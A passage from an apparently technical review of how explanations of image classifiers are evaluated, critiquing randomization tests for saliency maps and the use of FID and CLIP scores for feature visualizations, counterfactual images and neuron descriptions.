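Even a noise-free map shouldn't change completely early in the test. Binder and colleagues write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, which still has its trained parameters, and $g$ is the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a region of the image, no choice of $g$ can make the whole network respond to it, so a faithful map has to leave that region blank before and after $g$ is randomized. In their examples, the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass stayed irrelevant when they randomized the upper layers of a classifier.

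Large activations in the lower part also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed into a randomized neuron, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. If the model's behavior has barely changed, a faithful explanation shouldn't change much either.

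Binder and colleagues started from a disagreement between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the inputs layer by layer, both do badly on randomization tests. But on an occlusion test covering three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photos, both clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The occlusion test replaces the regions that a map marks as most important with blurred patches and measures how far the model's score falls. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this test is imperfect too, since partly blurred photos are unlike the ones the model learned from and other ways of altering the photos give different results. The disagreement alone therefore doesn't show which test is wrong.

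The theorem about noise seems to rule out ranking methods by SSIM. The argument about surviving structure only explains why a faithful map may change slowly while the lower layers are intact. Once every layer is random, no trained $\phi$ is left to preserve anything, so the argument doesn't justify the match between the two X-ray maps.

### Signs, blank pixels and faint patches

Many methods give a pixel a positive value if it supports the prediction and a negative value if it counts against it. Researchers often discard the sign before displaying or comparing maps. Suppose every value in a patch with mean 0 and variance 0.04 changes sign after randomization, so that evidence for "husky" becomes evidence against it and vice versa. SSIM between the signed patches is −0.98. If the researcher takes absolute values first, the patches are identical and SSIM is 1.

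Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in a note about an earlier version of the randomization results, showed how much such choices matter for Integrated Gradients. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset in which nearly 80% of a typical image is black. With a black image as its starting point, Integrated Gradients always assigns zero to black pixels, whatever the network has learned. Rank correlation counts these shared zeros as agreement. The correlation between absolute values stayed near 1 as they randomized the network. It fell to about 0.4 when they left out the black pixels, and to 0 when they instead kept the signs. The remaining 0.4 arose because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the image. Multiplying one digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave about the same correlation (0.424). They added that none of this shows that the method is trustworthy.

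Keeping the signs doesn't fix SSIM, which stayed high for Integrated Gradients even when Adebayo and colleagues computed it on signed maps. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) traces much of this to multiplying by the image, which copies the photo's structure into every map. Without the multiplication, SSIM after randomization was roughly half as high. Rank correlation was near zero with or without it, so two common similarity measures gave different results for the same pairs of maps. The image results also didn't carry over to text. For a network that classifies film reviews, maps over words changed as soon as the first layer was randomized, even with the multiplication.

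The constants in the formula probably also contribute. In a faint patch where both variances are 0.0001, two unrelated maps with equal means get an SSIM of 0.0009/0.0011, or 0.82. So a map that is blank or nearly flat over most of the image can score high without sharing any information with the other map. This might partly explain GradCAM's high SSIM, since its maps are coarse and smooth. The same method can also look better or worse depending on how the researcher scales the maps before comparing them.

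### The choice of task

The digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a trained network should rely on it and a random network may respond to it too. The saliency maps for the two networks could then match even if the method is faithful to both. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the original experiments were confounded in this way, and that ImageNet photos have a milder version of the problem because they often show one centered object.

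They built tasks in which a correct map would look different from a map of everything in the image. In one, they placed two small photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of five classes. An accurate network has to use the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photos for a random one. The plain gradient did the same. Their evidence is mostly example maps rather than scores over a large test set, but it undermines the claim that Guided Backpropagation is always insensitive to the model.

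The result also makes the test less useful for choosing between methods, since it gives no reason to prefer either if both pass on a well-designed task. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test may be too easy to pass. However, passing on their tasks doesn't make Guided Backpropagation safe to use on ordinary photos. A developer examining the classifier that relies on snow needs a method whose map depends on the model, not one that would outline the dog for any model, and the espresso result doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation is such a method.

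### Repaired tests and current practice

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes meant to repair the test, building on a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023). One is a smooth version, which adds a little random noise to the input 50 times and averages the 50 maps to cancel much of their noise. It does the same for the randomized model before computing SSIM. It also randomizes from the bottom layer up, so that trained lower layers can't carry structure into the new map. Gradient-based methods got noticeably worse scores, as expected from the theorem. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

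The efficient version drops SSIM. It randomizes the whole model at once and calculates

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random model, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's values, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over their range. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Higher is better, on the reasoning that a random model should produce a more disordered explanation. A method that outputs pure noise should score about zero, since its maps are equally disordered before and after. In the experiments, random maps did rank lower than in the original test, but some real methods still ranked below them in some settings. Guided Backpropagation moved above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order.

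This version also has a flaw, because entropy depends on which values a map contains and not on where they are. If the highlighting moved from the snow to the dog without changing the map's mix of values, the score would be zero, the same as if the map hadn't changed.

Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are. A reliable test's results should stay stable under slight disturbances to the input or model and change under severe ones. Averaged over their 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, the efficient version scored 0.65, the smooth version 0.62 and the original 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The improvements are modest, and the scores measure consistency, not whether a test identifies the most faithful method. Every method they evaluated changed at least somewhat when the model became random, so all of them passed in the weakest sense.

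Several recent papers still run a randomization test on a new method, though not necessarily with SSIM. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffles the layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time, and reports rank correlations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares heatmaps but adds a fully random reference and a second measure that tracks changes inside the network instead of comparing maps. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports accuracy next to the rank correlation. On a bird-recognition dataset, the correlation fell from 1 to about 0 as accuracy fell from 92.0% to 1.5%. The drop in accuracy confirms that the randomization destroyed what the model had learned. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues) compares 11 methods on six measures, none of which randomizes the model. On images of skin,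 Guided Backpropagation had the best average rank for two of the study's three networks.

### What to conclude from a pass or a fail

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the randomization test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A clear failure is a good reason not to use a method to find faults in a model. A failure is clear if the map barely changes even when every layer is random and the model's outputs have changed. The researcher should also have kept the signs of the map's values, checked that blank or faint areas don't account for the similarity, and chosen a task where outlining the image's contents would give the wrong map. For example, if a method outlines the dog both before and after complete randomization of the husky classifier that relies on snow, its map doesn't show what the classifier uses. A high SSIM after randomizing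 only the top few layers is much weaker evidence against a method.

Passing the randomization test shows that the map changed when the model was randomized. This could be because the method is sensitive to what the model learned or because its maps are noisy. Two comparisons on the unaltered model help to distinguish these explanations. Running the method twice on the same photo detects methods that add random noise on each run. Running it again after a change to the photo too small to affect the prediction detects methods whose maps are repeatable but erratic. If SSIM is low in either comparison, a low SSIM after randomization is weak evidence that the method is sensitive to what the model learned.

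Even a method that is really sensitive to the model may not be faithful. A method that highlights the dog when the classifier is accurate and random pixels otherwise would pass the test, because randomization ruins the classifier's accuracy. But it would be wrong about every accurate classifier that relies on snow. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization changed the explanation. Among methods that pass, an SSIM of 0.1 rather than 0.3 is not evidence of greater faithfulness.

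## Using FID and related scores for generated images

Feature visualizations and counterfactual images, unlike heatmaps, are standalone pictures, so researchers can grade them like the output of an image generator, usually with FID.

### What FID measures

To compute FID, software passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception v3, the classifier that Adebayo and colleagues randomized in their experiments. It records the activations at a late layer, normally 2,048 numbers per image, which researchers call features. It then summarizes each set by the means of the features and by their covariances, which describe how much the features vary and how they vary together. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) gives the formula:

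$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the means for the real and generated images, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If there were only one feature, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, the formula would simplify to

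$$\text{FID}=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose that this single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across real photographs of huskies. One method produces images that correctly show the classifier's reliance on snow. They look odd, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their FID is 2² + 0.5², or 4.25. Another method makes pictures of huskies with an image generator and doesn't use the classifier at all. These have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so their FID is 0.01. Lower is better, so the method that doesn't use the classifier gets a much better score. The numbers are invented, but unfaithful images will get the better FID whenever they look more like photographs than faithful ones do.

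### Faults in measuring realism

In that example, FID correctly scored the second set of images as more realistic. But it has faults even as a measure of realism.

FID depends on the number of images used to compute it. Suppose two samples of 500 images come from the same collection, with 2,048 features that each have a variance of 1. The true distance is zero, but the two sample means of each feature will differ by chance, with an expected squared difference of 2/500, or 0.004. Over 2,048 features this adds up to about 8.2, before counting any errors in the covariances. With 50,000 images per sample, it would be about 0.08. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) describes this bias as well documented and notes that conclusions based on FID can depend substantially on sample size. Readers therefore shouldn't compare FID values from papers that used different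 numbers of images.

FID also treats the features as if they followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which is fully described by its mean and covariance, so it compares only those two statistics. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) shows that the features aren't Gaussian. As a result, FID can miss large differences between real and generated images. Suppose the values of one feature in real images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while half of the generated images have a value of −1 and half have a value of 1. Both sets have the same mean and standard deviation, so the FID is 0, even though no generated image has a value near 0, where real images are most common. *FLD+* (2024) demonstrates the same failure with a mixture of four Gaussians.

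FID also relies on Inception's features, which may not capture what matters in a given field. *M3-Score* (2026), which deals with synthetic medical scans, objects that these features encode the statistics of natural images rather than clinical information. It also describes two alternatives. The Kernel Inception Distance keeps the Inception features but drops FID's Gaussian assumption and its bias. CMMD also drops both, but uses CLIP's features instead. Its developers found cases where FID contradicted human evaluators or improved when they distorted the images. Both alternatives may well measure realism better than FID, but they would not help in the husky example, because they still compare the explanations with photographs and leave out the classifier.

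FID can even be insensitive to changes that people easily notice. In *Prediction of Scene Plausibility*, Nachmias, Fried and Shamir (2022) rendered images of furnished rooms and made some implausible, for example by lifting a desk into the air or turning a chair upside down. They divided the images into two normal and two implausible sets, with no room in more than one set, and averaged FID over ten repetitions. FID was 38.6 between the two normal sets, and 39.25 and 38.76 between a normal and an implausible set, so the implausible changes made almost no difference. It was only 35.56 between the two implausible sets, which suggests that the choice of rooms affected FID more than the implausible changes did. People recruited online told normal from implausible scenes with 92% accuracy, although Nachmias and colleagues discarded about 70% of the answers because the workers failed an attention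 check.

A low FID means that two sets of images have similar overall statistics in one network's features. It doesn't guarantee that the individual images make sense.

### Why realism got into feature visualization

It is reasonable to want feature visualizations to look natural, because optimizing an image without restrictions to activate a unit usually produces noise. The noise activates the unit strongly, but a person can learn very little from it about how the unit responds to photographs. Developers therefore restrict the optimization, and a realism score seems a natural way to check whether the restriction worked.

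*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which does this without a trained image generator. Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (magnitude) and an alignment (phase). MACO fixes the strengths at their average over natural photographs and adjusts only the alignments, which matter more for how people recognize objects.

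They also proposed three scores, which they describe as the first systematic evaluation of such methods:

- The plausibility score measures how far a visualization is from real images of the same class, using activations in the network's intermediate layers.
- FID compares the whole set of visualizations with real images, using Inception's features.
- The transferability score is the share of visualizations that other classifiers assign to the intended class.

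MACO beat two older methods on all three. On a network called FlexiViT, for instance, its FID was 230.68, compared with 250.25 for the standard method since 2017, called Fourier in the comparison. Another classifier, VGG16, recognized 64% of MACO's images and 30% of Fourier's. The FID values are probably inflated for every method because they come from only 500 visualizations per network.

Transferability rewards agreement with models other than the one being explained, so it can penalize an accurate explanation. A visualization of the snow-based classifier's "husky" output might correctly show nothing but snow. Other classifiers that rely on the dog would not call that image a husky, so the snow-based classifier's unusual fault would give the visualization a low score.

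Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may have to depart from natural images to reveal spurious features (accidental patterns like the snow), and that their scores might then get worse. They also left methods with learned priors out of the comparison. A learned prior is a model of what images normally look like, such as a trained image generator. Methods that use one would inevitably do better on FID and plausibility, because the prior makes their output resemble natural images whatever the target model has learned.

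Experiments with parts of MACO switched off show that less realistic images can excite a network more. With everything switched on, the FID on FlexiViT was 211.0, and the average strength of the class output that the images were meant to excite was 5.12. Removing the transparency mask, the random cropping and the added noise worsened FID to 324.5 but raised the output to 11.7. Choosing settings by FID therefore favors images that the target model responds to less, although a stronger response doesn't make an image more faithful, since noise can excite a network too.

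The most relevant evidence for MACO comes from a separate experiment, in which Fel and colleagues showed 174 people two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and asked which copy would activate a given unit more. People who had seen MACO's visualizations of the unit did significantly better than people who had seen Fourier's. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualizations. The correct answers came from the target model's activations, so this result, unlike the FID values, is evidence that the images carry information about the model.

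### A table with three different winners

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared their method of the same name with the methods MACO, Fourier and DeepInversion. VITAL collects reference images, by default 50 training photographs of the class, then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations inside the target model are distributed similarly to those of the references.

They report three scores for each network. Accuracy is the share of visualizations that the target model assigns to the intended class. FID measures realism. The CLIP score is the percentage of visualizations for which CLIP picks the right class name from the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

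On ResNet50, DeepInversion has a better FID than VITAL (35.76 against 58.79), but VITAL has a much better CLIP score (66.62 against 29.90). Both have an accuracy of about 100%. The scores seem to measure different things: DeepInversion's images resemble real ones in ResNet50's features, while VITAL's are easier to identify with CLIP. Treating each score as a measure of faithfulness would lead to conflicting conclusions, with DeepInversion more faithful by FID, VITAL more faithful by CLIP score, and the two about equal by accuracy.

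The results for ViT-L-16, a larger network of a newer design, are stranger. CLIP named 68.17% of VITAL's images correctly but only 64.78% of real photographs, even though the photographs were ones that the target model had classified correctly. By this score, the synthetic images are better than reality. They certainly aren't more realistic, since Görgün and colleagues themselves say that some resemble paintings by Manet. Presumably a visualization shows a typical example of the class, while a real photograph may show the object from behind, half hidden or next to something else. The CLIP score rewards images that match a class name well, and it would do so whichever network they were supposed to explain. (CLIP's own blind spots add a further complication.)

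The FID column requires more care, because the result depends on which network supplied the features. The main text says that they came from ResNet50 for every target model. But an appendix lists FID with ResNet50's features and with the target model's own features, and the values in the main table match the second set. The choice changes some of the rankings:

| Target model | Method | FID, target model's own features | FID, ResNet50's features | CLIP score |
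|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 35.76 | 35.76 | 29.90 |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 58.79 | 58.79 | 66.62 |
| DenseNet121 | DeepInversion | 0.20 | 93.26 | 10.00 |
| DenseNet121 | VITAL | 0.27 | 79.40 | 58.70 |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 2,318.90 | 280.77 | 17.53 |
| ViT-L-32 | Fourier | 1,983.09 | 331.86 | 10.30 |

Switching from one set of features to the other reverses the ranking of DeepInversion and VITAL on DenseNet121, and of MACO and Fourier on ViT-L-32. Comparisons of FID across networks also mean little. Doubling every feature value would quadruple FID without changing any image, so an FID of 0.27 on one network doesn't indicate better images than 58.79 on another.

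One advantage of using the target model's features is that replacing the model would change the score, which isn't true of ordinary FID. The score measures whether the target model represents the visualizations much as it represents real photographs.

For VITAL, however, this makes the test circular. The method adjusts its images until their activations in the target model match those of real photographs, and FID then measures how well they match in that same model. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the score is aligned with their objective. A good score confirms that the optimization worked, but it can't show that matching activations was the right objective. Scores computed with ResNet50's features are less circular when the target model is a different network. VITAL scores best on all four such networks, which is decent evidence that its images are more realistic than its competitors'.

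Matching photographs can also bring in things that the model doesn't use. If most of the reference photographs of huskies show both a dog and snow, the network may have activations for both, and VITAL will try to reproduce both, even if only the snow affects the answer. Görgün and colleagues noticed this problem, and for units inside the network they use LRP to weight the activations by how relevant each is to the unit. For whole classes, they leave the weights out by default. When they added them for "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image suggested that the network used only the cap and the color of the spores. They describe a trade-off between images that people find easy to interpret and faithfulness to the model's exact reasoning. The main table covers whole classes, so its scores are for the version without weights, which includes more of what people expect to see.

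Two further experiments show that the scores depend only loosely on the target model. The first added 20 images from outside the class to the references for ResNet50. FID worsened from 58.79 to 113.30 and the CLIP score fell from 66.62 to 47.30, but accuracy on the target model was 99.90% before and 99.93% after. Changing the references had changed the supposed explanation of an unchanged network, and accuracy, the only score based on the network's decisions, did not reflect this. The second experiment varied the number of references. Increasing it from 5 to 50 worsened FID from 40.30 to 58.79 but improved the CLIP score from 57.60 to 66.62.

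For units inside ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues used a more direct test. They compared how strongly 90 units responded to their visualizations and to the 50 real images that activated each unit most. A result of 0.5 would mean that visualizations and top images were equally likely to produce the stronger response. VITAL scored 0.56, Fourier 0.31 and MACO 0.26. This at least establishes that VITAL's images activate the units they are meant to describe, which neither FID nor the CLIP score could do. (A user study, which also favored VITAL, mainly concerns how well people could interpret the images.)

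### Whether the network treats a visualization like a photograph

A visualization can activate the right output through intermediate units that photographs don't usually activate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on Inception-V1, an earlier relative of the network used to compute FID. They reasoned that a good visualization of "cat" should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

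They made ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen classes, using the standard method from 2017. At each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a visualization and those for photographs of the same class. They then scaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

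The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third, towards the output that the visualization was designed to activate. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Low similarity in the early layers may be harmless, because a visualization doesn't need natural colors or textures to show what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features. But similarity was also low in layers that researchers associate with parts of objects, where a picture of a cat should have something in common with a cat. They conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images, though they treat passing the check as necessary, not sufficient. The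 experiment covered one network, one method and ten classes, so newer methods might do better. VITAL probably would because it matches activations at several layers, but that also means a good result would again be partly circular.

They also demonstrated that someone who controls a network can change its visualizations while leaving its behavior on natural images almost unchanged.

Even perfectly realistic images would have a more basic limit. A visualization approximates the input to which a unit responds most strongly, which tells us little about how the unit responds to other inputs. For example, two units could respond to a single quantity between 0 and 1, both with their lowest response at 0 and their highest at 1. The first stays at its minimum until 0.5 and then rises. The second rises immediately, reaches its maximum at 0.5 and stays there. An image with the quantity at 1 is a correct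 visualization of both units, so any score computed from that image and a set of photographs would be the same for both, even though at 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose someone knows only which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. If the neural network has no further restrictions, they are not guaranteed to predict the unit's other responses any better than if they always guessed the value halfway between the two. Because this is a worst-case result, people can still do better than chance on particular units, as they have in experiments, but they can't tell from the visualization alone which units those are.

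### Scores for counterfactual images

Counterfactual images come closer to testing the target model, because the method has to change the model's decision. They can still fail to explain that decision. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2024) gives an example in which an existing method edits a photograph that a classifier correctly identifies as a jay until the classifier identifies it as a bulbul, another bird. The result looks realistic, but the method has changed the bird's head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so a viewer can't tell why the decision changed.

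Papers on counterfactual images commonly report some of the following scores. Each has a trivial way to do well:

| Score | What it compares | Better | A trivial way to do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | All edited images with all originals | Lower | Return every photograph unchanged |
| sFID | Edited images with originals other than their own | Lower | Return every photograph unchanged |
| SSIM | Each edited image with its own original | Higher | Return every photograph unchanged |
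| LPIPS | Each edited image with its own original, using a network's features to approximate how similar people find them | Lower | Return every photograph unchanged |
| Flip rate | The target model's decision with the intended one | Higher | Return any photograph that the model already assigns to the intended class |

Of these five, only the flip rate uses the target model's decisions.

Unchanged pixels improve FID because most of an edited photograph is still a real photograph. If a method returned every image untouched, the two sets would be identical and FID would be 0. Sobieski and colleagues point out this bias, which sFID is designed to reduce. sFID splits the images into groups and compares the edited images in one group with the originals in another, so that no edited image is compared with its own original. This removes only part of the advantage, because an untouched photograph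 is still as realistic as any other, so a method that changes very little will still get a good sFID.

Their own results show how large the effect can be. Their method, RCSB, edits only a chosen region of the photograph. In one experiment, they used Integrated Gradients to select the 20% of the image that seemed most important to the classifier. In another, they randomly paired photographs with freeform masks covering 10% to 20% of the image, so the regions didn't depend on the classifier. The other main settings were the same.

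| Task | FID, region from Integrated Gradients | FID, random region | Flip rate, region from Integrated Gradients | Flip rate, random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and horse | 9.51 | 6.7 | 97.4% | 87.6% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 23.4 | 9.0 | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 31.3 | 12.4 | 100.0% | 96.9% |

FID was better in all three tasks when the region was chosen at random. Sobieski and colleagues explain that random regions often miss both whole objects and the pixels most important to the classifier, so the method may leave much of the region unchanged. The random regions were also somewhat smaller. Whatever the reason, choosing where to edit without using the classifier improved FID but lowered the flip rate. When the region covered the entire animal, FID rose to between 32.8 and 52.0, although the flip rate was about 99%.

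RCSB's FID is also far lower than that of older methods, which edit the whole image and mostly scored between about 33 and 121 on these tasks. Some of that gap must come from the pixels that RCSB can't change. The restriction is still useful because if everything outside the region is identical, the cause of the changed decision must lie inside it. That conclusion follows from the design of the experiment and would hold even if the FID were very poor.

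### What a flipped decision leaves open

Reporting several scores together rules out the trivial methods. A method that returns the original image fails on the flip rate, and one that returns an unrelated photograph fails on SSIM and LPIPS. But an edit that makes several changes at once can score well on all of them.

Suppose the snow-based classifier labels a photograph of a husky on snow "husky", and a method edits the photograph until the label changes to "wolf". The edited image shows a wolf on grass, looks realistic and resembles the original. A viewer will probably conclude that the classifier responded to the change of animal, when replacing the snow would have been enough. To test which change affected the label, a researcher could run the classifier on two more versions of the image, one with the wolf on snow and one with the husky on grass.

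A decision can also flip because of changes no one can see. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) warns that putting too much weight on similarity to the original can produce adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that fool a classifier. Such an image would have an excellent SSIM, LPIPS and flip rate, but would not show which visible features matter. FID is useful as a supporting check because a high score can indicate that the edited images are very unlike the classifier's training photographs, in which case its decisions about them may not represent its normal behavior.

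Sobieski and colleagues also report COUT, another measure that uses the classifier. It copies the edited pixels into the original photograph step by step, starting with those that changed most, and tracks how quickly the classifier moves from the old class to the new one. The scale runs from −1 to 1. On the zebra and horse task, a version of the older method ACE flipped 81% of decisions but had a COUT of −0.25. RCSB flipped 94.7% in its best configuration, with a COUT of 0.74. The largest changes in ACE's images therefore often weren't enough to move the decision on their own. COUT has weaknesses too, since a half-edited photograph can look unnatural and a large change in pixel values isn't always meaningful. Still, it gives information about which changes mattered that the flip rate doesn't.

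Cao and colleagues' method, LeapFactual, moves an image towards another class in small steps. Their results show the usual trade-off between changing the classifier's decision and preserving the image. They used CLIP to classify 1,024 generated portraits as "smiling face" or "face". With 5 steps, 70.6% of the edited faces reached the intended class, with an LPIPS of 0.149. With 20 steps, 99.3% did, and LPIPS rose slightly to 0.180. Randomly paired faces had an LPIPS of 0.555, so the edited portraits remained recognizably similar to the originals. These results show that LeapFactual edits images well, but not whether CLIP was responding to the mouth, the cheeks or the eyes.

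Another experiment by Cao and colleagues shows that a better picture of a class can be a worse explanation of a classifier. They trained a weak classifier on 20% of a collection of galaxy images, and it reached 81.07% accuracy. LeapFactual can stop editing an image as soon as this classifier's decision changes, or it can add more features of the new class to produce what they call a reliable counterfactual. They added the edited images to the training data, labeling each with the target class of its edit. Adding the full set of ordinary counterfactuals lowered accuracy to 79.67%, while the full set of reliable ones raised it to 82.37%.

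They explain that the ordinary counterfactuals lie on the weak classifier's own boundary between classes, while the reliable ones lie closer to the true boundary. The reliable ones are therefore better examples of galaxies. But the ordinary ones are probably more useful for finding the weak classifier's mistakes, because they show how small a change can alter its prediction, even when the result isn't a convincing member of the new class. A realism score would favor the reliable ones, which don't show this.

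### When the generator supplies the answer

Most methods for making counterfactual images use an image generator, because editing pixels directly tends to produce adversarial examples. The generator has learned from its training data what objects look like and what usually appears with them, so when it turns a husky into a wolf, it may add a longer muzzle, yellow eyes and a forest. The target model may have responded to only one of these changes, or only to something a viewer wouldn't notice.

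Fel et al. and Görgün et al. both raise the concern that when a generator helps make a feature visualization, it is hard to separate the target model's contribution from the generator's. Görgün et al. suggest that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, might make visualizations photorealistic, but warn that they could introduce their own artifacts and reduce faithfulness. FID can't detect this problem, and using a better generator will usually improve the FID score.

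The risk is greater when the generator was trained on much more data than the target model. Sobieski and colleagues compare a classifier trained on about 1 million ImageNet images with Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on 5 billion images. Stable Diffusion can produce a realistic edit that flips the classifier's decision but includes features absent from the classifier's training data. It is unclear what the classifier's response to those features explains, so the researchers use a generator trained on the same data as the classifier.

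That reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove the confound. A generator trained on the same photographs could learn that huskies appear on snow and have pointed ears, even if the classifier learned only about the snow. Its edits would tend to change the snow and the ears together. Restricting the edit to a region helps if the dog and the snow are in different regions, but not if the features are two parts of the same face.

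A negative control would test for this directly. A researcher could run the same generator with the same photographs and intended classes, but replace the target model with one that relies on something else, such as a classifier that uses the dog instead of the snow. If the edited images look much the same for both classifiers, the generator is making most of the visible change. FID or LPIPS could measure the difference between the two sets of edited images, as SSIM does for two heatmaps in a randomization test. Identical edits can't be faithful to both classifiers, but a difference wouldn't prove that the images are faithful.

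## Using CLIP scores for descriptions of neurons

The VITAL experiments used CLIP to score feature visualizations by how well they matched class names. Researchers also use CLIP to score neuron descriptions. Depending on what they compare, the score can be anything from a measure of similar wording to a real test of the target model.

The best-known formula is CLIPScore:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),0)$$

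Here $v$ is CLIP's vector for an image, $c$ is its vector for a text, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores over the range from 0 to 1. For example, a cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75. On one set of captions graded by experts, CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the grades. The correlation for BLEU was only 0.31, even though BLEU compares each caption with human-written ones and CLIPScore does not.

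Unlike a caption, which describes one image, a neuron description makes a claim about all images. It implies that the neuron is active on images that fit the description and inactive on the rest. The CLIP score formula doesn't specify which images to use, and this choice matters more than the formula.

### Comparing a description with a class name

The simplest approach doesn't generate any images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons with words from a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. It runs a large set of photographs through both the target model and CLIP, then picks the word whose CLIP scores across the photographs best match the neuron's activations.

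They checked the labels on the output layer of ResNet-50, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class. A good label for the "sea lion" unit should mean something close to "sea lion". They measured closeness as the cosine between the vectors of the label and the class name, once with CLIP's text network and once with a sentence encoder called mpnet.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, used the same check for their method, Describe-and-Dissect. The method captions the images that activate a neuron most and has a language model summarize the captions into candidate descriptions. An image generator then makes images from each candidate, and the method chooses a description partly by how strongly these images activate the neuron. The table combines results from the two papers. It includes two older methods, Network Dissection,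 which relies on human labels, and MILAN, which relies on human-written descriptions.

| Method | Cosine with class name, CLIP | Cosine with class name, mpnet |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.760 | 0.459 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 words | 0.790 | 0.526 |

Which of the older methods scores higher depends on which of the two encoders is used. CLIP-Dissect also benefits from its word list, which can contain the class name or something close to it, so Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of their comparison. When Oikarinen and Weng gave CLIP-Dissect the ImageNet class names as its list, its CLIP cosine rose to 0.990.

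A more basic limit is that a class name describes what developers trained a unit to detect, which may not be what it detects. The "husky" output of the snow-based classifier responds to snow, so "snow" would be the right description, but it would score worse than "husky". The comparison therefore works only for output units known to detect the class they are named after.

Units inside the network have no class name. One substitute is the MILANNOTATIONS dataset, in which three people described the images that most activated each neuron. Bai and colleagues compared three methods with these annotations on 103 neurons where the annotators agreed relatively well. They also gave every neuron the same label, "depictions". On average, this constant label scored higher than all three methods, with a CLIP cosine of 0.786 compared with 0.777 for the best of them. It also scored higher on mpnet, with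 0.250 compared with 0.197, and on BERTScore.

This is a negative control, since a constant label contains no information about any particular neuron, and the score failed it. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the annotations, which differ so much that a vague label is reasonably close to all of them. They conclude that the dataset is too unreliable to serve as ground truth.

### Comparing a description with the images that activate a unit most

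A researcher can instead collect the 10 or 20 images that activate a neuron most and compute the average CLIPScore between these images and the description. This is an improvement because the images depend on the target model, but they show very little of the neuron's behavior.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how little. They set the neurons of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) on each of 50,000 photographs. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the photographs that activated the neuron most:

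| Photographs included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
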